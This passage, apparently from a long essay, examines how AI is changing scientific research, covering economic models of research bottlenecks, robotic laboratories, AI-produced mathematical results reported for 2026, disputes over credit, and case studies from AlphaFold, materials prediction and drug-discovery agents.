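Agrawal and colleagues, drawing on Demis Hassabis, argue that AI search works best when a problem has a huge number of possible combinations, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. In 2025, they expected human judgement to stay essential for about ten years where data are sparse. The mathematical results of 2026 make that forecast look too cautious for problems with a clear goal, but it may still hold for choosing which questions deserve an answer.

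A laboratory can check whether an AI's ranking of candidates is helping. One reader of Blekhman's essay suggested testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones in each round. If both groups succeeded equally often over many rounds, the ranking would not be helping.

### Finding ways round slow steps

In economics, the marginal return on something is what one more unit of it adds. Amodei illustrates "marginal returns to intelligence" with an air force that has run out of planes, where another pilot would add little. He thinks five things can similarly limit progress when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human and legal constraints, and the laws of physics.

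In Jones's model, the marginal return on improving machines equals their share of research spending. If that share is a third, machines that are 10% more productive speed up progress by about 3%. The return shrinks as machines get better at the same tasks, because their share of spending falls. After a hundredfold improvement, that share is only about 5%, and another 10% improvement speeds up progress by about half a percent.

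But Amodei does not think the other factors will stay fixed. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" by them at first and then to find ways around them. An AI might develop a test on cultured cells that replaces months of work on live animals, help build an instrument that collects the missing data, or design trials that need fewer patients. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, and objects to treating AI as a tool for analysing other people's data. In Jones's model, a better analysis tool raises M, while a virtual biologist also raises γ.

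Genome sequencing is a good precedent. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and about $2.7 billion, and a laboratory can now sequence one in a day or two for a few hundred dollars. Biologists achieved this by inventing methods that read millions of fragments at once, rather than by making each step of the old method slightly faster. Jones could reply that drug development did not speed up as much, because other steps still took years.

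A new method also needs validation, which can depend on the slow process it is meant to replace. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of ageing would let researchers test treatments without waiting decades. But researchers must first show that people whose markers improve stay healthy for longer. Stored blood samples from old studies could shorten that work, and once a marker was validated, every later trial would benefit.

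Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some delays would remain. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would leave more time for experiments that must be done in sequence. A discovery that needs eight successive rounds of mouse experiments at three months each takes two years, even if a million AIs are working on other discoveries. An AI might need only three rounds where a person needs eight, but it could not skip experiments whose results nobody can deduce.

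### Research or the rest of the economy?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's benefits will come from outside research. They estimate that private and public research and development (R&D) each added about 0.2 percentage points to annual US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work grew by 1.9% a year, so R&D accounts for roughly 20% of that growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work offers much larger gains.

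They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It was enough for writing papers and grant applications, but not for handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it would already have taken over many easier jobs.

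The estimate of 20% probably understates what research contributes. When a firm buys its first computers, the statistics count them as more equipment per worker, even though research made them possible. Economic output also misses much of the value of medicine. A cancer cure that gave retired people ten more healthy years would add little to output per hour. Erdil and Barnett consider whether the data understate R&D's contribution, but argue that too many other factors affect productivity across countries and periods for R&D to explain most of the variation.

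There are also reasons to expect AI to move into research early. Researchers are expensive to employ, so automating some of their work saves more money. Failed attempts also matter less in research, because one brilliant result can make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. In mathematics, AI produced substantial contributions in 2026 without first taking over most ordinary jobs. That is consistent with Erdil and Barnett's task list, because mathematics requires little physical work.

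Erdil and Barnett's conclusion about economic value does not contradict the gains-first view, which concerns discoveries. Their task list is more of a problem for that view. If all 14 tasks counted equally and AI took over only the six, Jones's cap would be about 7, or about 3 if half of the machine tasks did not improve. AI agents can already do parts of some tasks that Erdil and Barnett excluded, such as planning studies. To raise the cap much further, AI would also need to do the physical work.

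### Robotic laboratories

A robotic laboratory could raise the cap in two ways, by taking over physical tasks from people and by making the equipment more productive. Robots can already run many experiments quickly. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to run 688 experiments in eight days in an ordinary laboratory. It found a mixture that produced hydrogen from water six times as fast as the one it started with. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 recipes for making protein without living cells. The best recipe cut the cost of production by 40%.

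The laboratory tested the recipes in six rounds, so GPT-5 could use earlier results to plan a new round only five times. Running thousands of tests in parallel helps most when the AI can list many promising options in advance, and less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

When robots speed up experiments, interpreting the results can become the next bottleneck if it still requires experts. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 inorganic compounds in 17 days and reported succeeding with 41. Outside chemists who re-examined the data concluded that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the compounds was new.

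Most drug research cannot be done with robot arms alone. In mid-2026 Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that only one of its six modules is for drug design. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. Capable built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. It was still hiring engineers to connect the robotic arms, so much of the speed came from removing queues.

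This is a large gain for an experiment that used to spend weeks waiting for a supplier or an approval, and other laboratories could copy it without better AI. The remaining time depends on the biology. Human cells that divide once a day need ten days to multiply a thousandfold, whether people or robots look after them. A large enough robotic laboratory could test 1,000 drugs on 1,000 groups of mice at once, but the standard study of whether a drug causes cancer in mice would still take about two years.

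## Cases from mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematical research lacks most of the bottlenecks that slow laboratory research, and between May and November 2026 AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Some solutions took a single prompt, while others took weeks of work with a mathematician.

### May: the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row make eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid makes 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much. Specifically, he thought that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1+δ) once n was large enough.

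On May 20 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. The company had given a general-purpose reasoning model a collection of Erdős problems as a test. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Alon, Bloom and their seven colleagues checked the argument themselves, without Lean, and condensed it to a few pages.

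### How the construction works

Each point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi. Two points are one unit apart exactly when their difference has absolute value 1, so the aim is to find a set of points with many such pairs.

1. Erdős started with the grid of whole-number points. If you shrink it by a factor of 5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four, because 3² + 4² = 5². In algebraic terms, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. The prime 13 splits in the same way, so shrinking the grid by 5 × 13 gives 36 neighbours. But each new prime is larger than the last, the grid needs far more points, and the gain tails off.
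2. The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. A *number field* is a system made by adding numbers such as i or √5 to the fractions. Its *degree* is how many fractions it takes to specify one member: two for a + bi, four once √5 is included. A prime can split further in a larger field. For example, 101 is (10 + i)(10 − i) among the numbers a + bi, and adding √5 splits it into four factors. In the fields that Alon and colleagues use, 101 has as many factors as the degree. Every pair of factors offers a new choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the degree.
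3. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the field. The proof therefore sorts the combinations into classes, such that comparing two from the same class does give a number of absolute value 1. The fullest class must hold at least the average share. If there aren't too many classes, plenty of usable numbers remain.
4. The whole numbers of a field of degree 2f form a regular grid in 2f dimensions, or equivalently in f separate planes. The proof takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only their positions in one plane. The fields have a symmetry which ensures that a number with absolute value 1 in one plane has it in all of them. Adding such a number never moves a point far, so enough points stay inside the region.
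5. The number of points also grows exponentially with the degree. Suppose each step up multiplied the points by 1,000 and the neighbours per point by 2. Then each of n points would have about n^0.1 neighbours, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2. Any fixed power like this refutes the conjecture.
6. Finally, such fields must exist in unlimited degree without the number of classes growing too fast. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies them.

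The real gain is much smaller than in that example. The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 0.014. With that value, having ten times as many points guarantees each point only about 3% more neighbours.

### What kind of idea was it?

All the tools were in the literature, but letting the degree of the number field grow without limit was new to this problem. Sawin explains that a person who tried number fields would probably have given up, because any single field, used as Erdős used his, gives exactly Erdős's bound, which doesn't suggest that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked briefly for a counterexample in fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

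Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine authors would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and told them to look for one. She may well be right, but nobody had done so in 80 years because nearly everyone believed Erdős's conjecture. Arul Shankar, who read the edited version of the model's reasoning, notes that the model mostly tried to build a counterexample and became methodical once it reached the key idea. He thinks models can now have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI more modestly told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

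Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the known grid, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that this list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture on distinct distances would need a longer one. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

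*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run on the same problem by many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds they arrived at the same central design, so the result did not depend on one secret model. However, the experimenters already knew that the problem had a solution, which gave them a good reason to persist.

### August: ten results for $2,000

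On August 1, OpenAI released ten more results from a version of its Astra model. OpenAI said the tokens for all ten cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument in Lean.

One of the results concerns the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees, when a coloured thread joins every two guests, that some three are joined to one another by a single colour. The number is six with two colours and 17 with three, and the new proof shows that it grows faster than exponentially as colours are added. Another result determines, in every dimension, the largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only whole-number grid point inside it. In the plane, this is an area of 4.5. The model also tightened the limits on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space. It also constructed the first *non-sofic* group,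 answering the long-standing question of whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, like the turns of a Rubik's cube, and it is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as you like.

### September: Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it, as the official problem allows. A vortex then shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster while its energy stays finite. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences.

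This took far more human steering than the unit distance problem. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents settled a similar question for frictionless fluids in 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to pass useful insights between groups. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and produced around 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

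The proof also completed a programme of work begun by humans. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to stack infinitely many smooth flows so that together they break down, but this required a force that was not smooth, and the missing step was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

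### October: 372 families of results

OpenAI next gave the same model about 4,000 problems. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and it soon withdrew three of the manuscripts. Each family contains a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. The Indian Express reported that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. According to thezvi, the prompt included the instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

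By one ranking, the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. It disproved Hadwiger's conjecture, a generalisation of the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Another result limits how closely fractions can approximate π.

At release, 127 of the solved problems had Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors and promised to correct them. All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs.

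### November: the Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Riemann linked these errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is his conjecture that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. It implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. OpenAI had already shown in its October release that none of these points has a real part above 7/8.

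Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes how they divided the work. He had a plan to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

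His example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system. The argument uses functions that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. The new proof imitates it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that the chain should have length √X for a sum over numbers up to X, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof.

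Members of the Lean community certified the proof within a day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, and separate programs checked the steps. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo released an unfinished draft of a human proof, more than 900 pages long and the product of nearly 12 years' work without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible. If the proof holds up, Claude reached the answer sooner than people would have without AI, perhaps by a few years.

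### Elliptic curves: a record without a new idea

In the search for unusual elliptic curves, by contrast, AI broke records but made no progress on the main question. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches this curve at that point meets it again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and drawing more lines through known points produces every other solution in fractions. One starting point is enough, so the curve has *rank* 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on. The main question is whether ranks have an upper limit, which nobody knows.

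Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Ava Howell reached 30 and then 31 within days in August 2026, using an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt. Others have since found three curves of rank at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Samuel Li, an engineer and one of the leading searchers, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves.

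All the new curves came from a method Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular kind of surface to produce curves of high rank. Li found several new surfaces that work, so the search involved more than computing power. But more examples cannot prove that ranks are unbounded. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, says a proof would need "some kind of genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that anyone has one.

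AI's failure to produce an idea within a few months is weak evidence that it cannot. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when an Anthropic staff member asked it to try in August, but improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. The proof of the hypothesis came three months later.

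### Why Erdős problems suited AI

Erdős posed thousands of problems, mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models did well early. Many take a sentence to state and need little background theory. They also vary greatly in difficulty, so a model that could solve only the easy ones could still make progress. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives much of the credit to Thomas Bloom, who collected the problems on a website in 2023 and clarified the ambiguous ones. AI laboratories could then use his list as a test.

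Some problems had also received little attention. In January two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved one with a publicly available model, after learning to present the problem to the model as easier than it was. By contrast, most specialists in the field had thought about the unit distance conjecture. It probably remained unsolved because they had put their effort into proving it, when it was false.

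In May, Daniel Litt, another of the nine, said that AI had barely affected his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where people develop long programmes of theory more than they solve separate problems. But the October release included a case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous questions in that area. A special suitability for Erdős problems therefore explains AI's early results better than its recent ones.

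### Published successes, unpublished failures

The few complete tallies show limited success, though they come from older systems. By May 2025 a team had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In January 2026 a DeepMind-led team ran Gemini on 700 open Erdős problems. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May 2026 another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each.

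Such a calculation isn't possible for OpenAI's October release. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but a family is not the same as a problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also describes the manuscripts as those the company judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve.

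There were also false alarms. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions online (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Barreto and Price's first success was on a problem that Erdős himself had resolved in 1977. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

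One proof verified in Lean is enough to show that AI can make a substantial contribution, however many failed attempts preceded it. But predicting whether AI will solve the next problem on a list requires knowing about those failures.

### Who deserves the credit?

Several mathematicians complained that OpenAI's papers presented other people's ideas as new. Stephen Miller says that the August sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. He told Scientific American that the practice seemed "completely systematic" (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). The key step in the non-sofic result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians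 and would update the paper. It has also argued that putting a human name on an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the result came about.

The Navier–Stokes dispute was over unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent about a year working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, partly using OpenAI's models, and had solved a version of the frictionless problem. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their progress, and Buckmaster suggested that its researchers or agents might have benefited from his work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication and that nobody accessed specific user data, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises that the pair solved their version of the problem first. The dispute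 may do lasting damage, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries at all.

The missing citations matter less for judging what AI can do than for judging OpenAI's conduct. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and the earlier papers did not contain proofs of the final theorems. But the omissions made the results look more original than they were.

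### Does an unread proof advance understanding?

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the laboratories were using open problems as benchmarks and might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues also signed. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which said it disapproved of testing closed models on open problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. OpenAI continued the practice, but published estimates of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and promised to pay for conferences on the results.

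The unit distance proof is the laboratories' strongest example. Bloom judges AI proofs by whether they teach something new about the problem, and his answer for this one was "a moderated yes". He had hoped for new geometric tools, but the proof provided a construction instead. Within weeks, however, he and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, which said that a set cannot have both few sums and few products.

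Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing the Riemann proof without fully understanding it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. The Lean code has quickly become shorter, which is a start, but shorter code is not always easier to understand.

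People also have to want to do this work. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because "there is no point anymore". Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, enjoys turning a model's ideas into simpler and more general proofs. If more mathematicians react like Alon, proofs will accumulate faster than people can understand them.

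### What remains of the limits-early view

Language models have produced results that specialists count as advances. Some sceptics had thought this impossible because they believed the models only recombine what people have written. They may have been partly right about recombination, since the unit distance and non-sofic proofs did combine existing ideas, but they greatly underestimated what it could produce.

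Rising costs have not stopped progress either. The August results cost about $200 each, while the Navier–Stokes result cost at least 10,000 times as much. One would expect a gap like this if harder results are much rarer in a model's output. Even so, a few million dollars is little to spend on a problem that had been open for about 90 years.

The case for early limits in medicine is unchanged. Within mathematics, the doubt about new conceptual frameworks has weakened but not disappeared. Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's account suggests that the proof uses such a connection. Mathematicians can't judge whether it also contains the beginnings of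 a new theory until they have understood it.

People also chose the problems. Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute had already decided which questions were worth asking, so the 2026 results are poor evidence about whether an AI could pose a question that occupies mathematicians for the next century, though Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking questions and building theories too.

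## Cases from biology, medicine, materials and physics

Showing that a crystal exists or that a drug helps patients requires measurement, unlike checking a proof, which a computer can do. AI results in the natural sciences therefore face a series of tests, each slower than the one before. Few of the many results that have passed the early tests have reached the last one.

### AlphaFold and the data behind it

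AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that measuring the shape takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have had their shapes measured.

The CASP contest has tested programs that predict protein structures every two years since 1994, using proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet released. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program places close enough to their measured positions, and the assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

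AlphaFold2 depended on two kinds of data that biologists had collected over decades. One was the sequences of related proteins in many organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. The other was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there before publishing. The archive now holds structures for about 130,000 different proteins, and at $100,000 each, measuring them all would cost about $13 billion. Few other fields have an archive of that size and quality, so AlphaFold is a poor guide to how quickly AI will succeed elsewhere.

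A predicted structure also leaves most of a drug researcher's questions unanswered. It doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient, or whether a molecule that blocks it would be safe. Jedlička notes that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, has cautioned that the system has not solved biology or made drug design easy.

### What AlphaFold changed in research

Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which laboratories measured structures hardly changed up to early 2024, though it should have fallen if the predictions could replace experiments. This may be partly because experts prefer to continue the work they trained for.

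Researchers used AlphaFold2's predictions mostly to help with experiments. X-ray measurements of a protein crystal are easier to interpret if you start from a rough model of the protein. Crystallographers used to take that model from a similar protein, which was impossible when nobody had measured one. In such cases, the use of starting models rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold2, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). By the end of the study period, more than half of these structures relied on an AlphaFold model.

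Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology by comparing two groups of proteins from a curated list of 570,000. About 8% already had a measured structure, so AlphaFold added little information about them. It supplied the first structure for the other 92%. Papers about the second group increased by 16 to 25% relative to the first, and by more than 35% by 2024. In one case, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted a complex of three sperm proteins, one of which had no known role in reproduction, and the laboratory's experiments supported the prediction.

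The comparison cannot show how much of the increase was extra research and how much was research shifted from one group of proteins to the other. Either would be useful, since biologists had neglected many proteins just because they were hard to study.

Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies never publish much of this work. Any increase may also be delayed, because biologists have to show that a protein matters in a disease before a company looks for a molecule that blocks it, and they have only recently begun that research for many of these proteins.

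Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), at the research group Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49% more measured structures than comparable researchers. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but they could both be true if AlphaFold appealed most to people whose output was already rising. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also found that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, while the researchers themselves saw no such increase. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method.

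### Materials that exist on a computer

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its neural network GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and compared this to 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME predicted the energy of each candidate crystal, and researchers then checked the promising ones using density functional theory, physicists' standard approximation. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. About 380,000 of the structures remained stable when compared with the other new ones as well as with known compounds.

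This is a sensible first filter, but the calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, and it doesn't identify a reaction that would produce the compound or a use for it. In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri assessed whether the predicted compounds were new, plausible to make and useful. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria.

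When GNoME's results came out, other researchers had already made 736 of its 2.2 million predicted structures. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the 0.03% that critics sometimes calculate from these numbers isn't a success rate. The 736 support the predictions of stability but are weaker evidence of discovery, since chemists made those compounds without GNoME's help.

Researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 compounds from a list of computer predictions. Josh Leeman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that none of them was new, and traced much of the problem to disorder. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate in a fixed pattern, but in a furnace the metals often share the same positions at random, because heat favours disorder. The disordered crystal may have been in the literature for decades, yet a program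 that only considers ordered crystals will count it as a new compound. Leeman and colleagues estimated that this explained two-thirds of A-Lab's reported successes.

Researchers can tell the two versions apart because a regular pattern usually adds extra peaks to the X-ray measurement. An experienced crystallographer would look for those peaks, but A-Lab's software did not do so reliably. This limit is practical and fairly modest, since better software could check for disorder and chemists could confirm important results by hand.

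In 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, which generates crystals with a requested property. Given a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, it proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A laboratory made the compound and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, which is close enough to be useful. However, the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the material had been known since 1972.

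AI screening has produced some working materials. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million candidates for a solid battery electrolyte, the material that ions pass through. They reduced the list to 18 in about 80 hours of computing, then made and tested an electrolyte in which sodium replaces some of the lithium. Bisht and colleagues report that such cases are still scarce among solid electrolytes. A material predicted to conduct well may also conduct poorly in the laboratory, because ions get stuck at the boundaries between the grains of a real sample. AI has produced many candidate materials, but the number tested still depends on laboratory work.

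### Co-Scientist's proposals

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that suggest biological hypotheses and help test them. Both teams intend scientists to stay involved, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Google's Co-Scientist consists of several AI agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model. Some propose hypotheses and others criticise them, and a tournament then ranks the results. In its main test, it looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Specialists selected five drugs from its proposals, and an early version of the paper reported that three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. Some of these already had supporting evidence, so the team asked for less obvious candidates and tested three more, one of which worked.

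That one was KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme involved in cells' stress response and which nobody had tried against this cancer. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). That is a good result for a cell test, but most compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments, because they don't reach the tumour in sufficient amounts or they damage other organs.

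A second test, on liver scarring, came closer to comparing Co-Scientist with a person. The system suggested three kinds of drug target, and Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two more. In small clumps of human liver tissue, drugs aimed at two of the system's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs aimed at Peltz's two did not. This favours the AI, but five targets and one human expert are too few to establish that it chooses better. In a third test, Co-Scientist had to explain something about how bacteria spread antibiotic resistance that researchers had already worked out.

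### Robin and ripasudil

The other system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe the first version of its test on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. The work went as follows:

1. Robin's agents read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease. Robin chose to help a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris.
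2. After searching about 400 more papers, it listed 30 existing drugs and ranked them.
3. The researchers tested the top five, one of which was a combination of two drugs. One of the five, Y-27632, increased the clearing of debris.
4. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. A gene that helps cells pump out fats was three times as active as before.
5. Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

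*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's announcement of the result, described the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". The preprint shows a larger human role. People chose the disease, decided how many drugs to test, and replaced the debris Robin had recommended with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. Specialists wrote the detailed instructions that the data-analysis agent needed, and their preferences shaped the instructions for the model that ranked the drugs.

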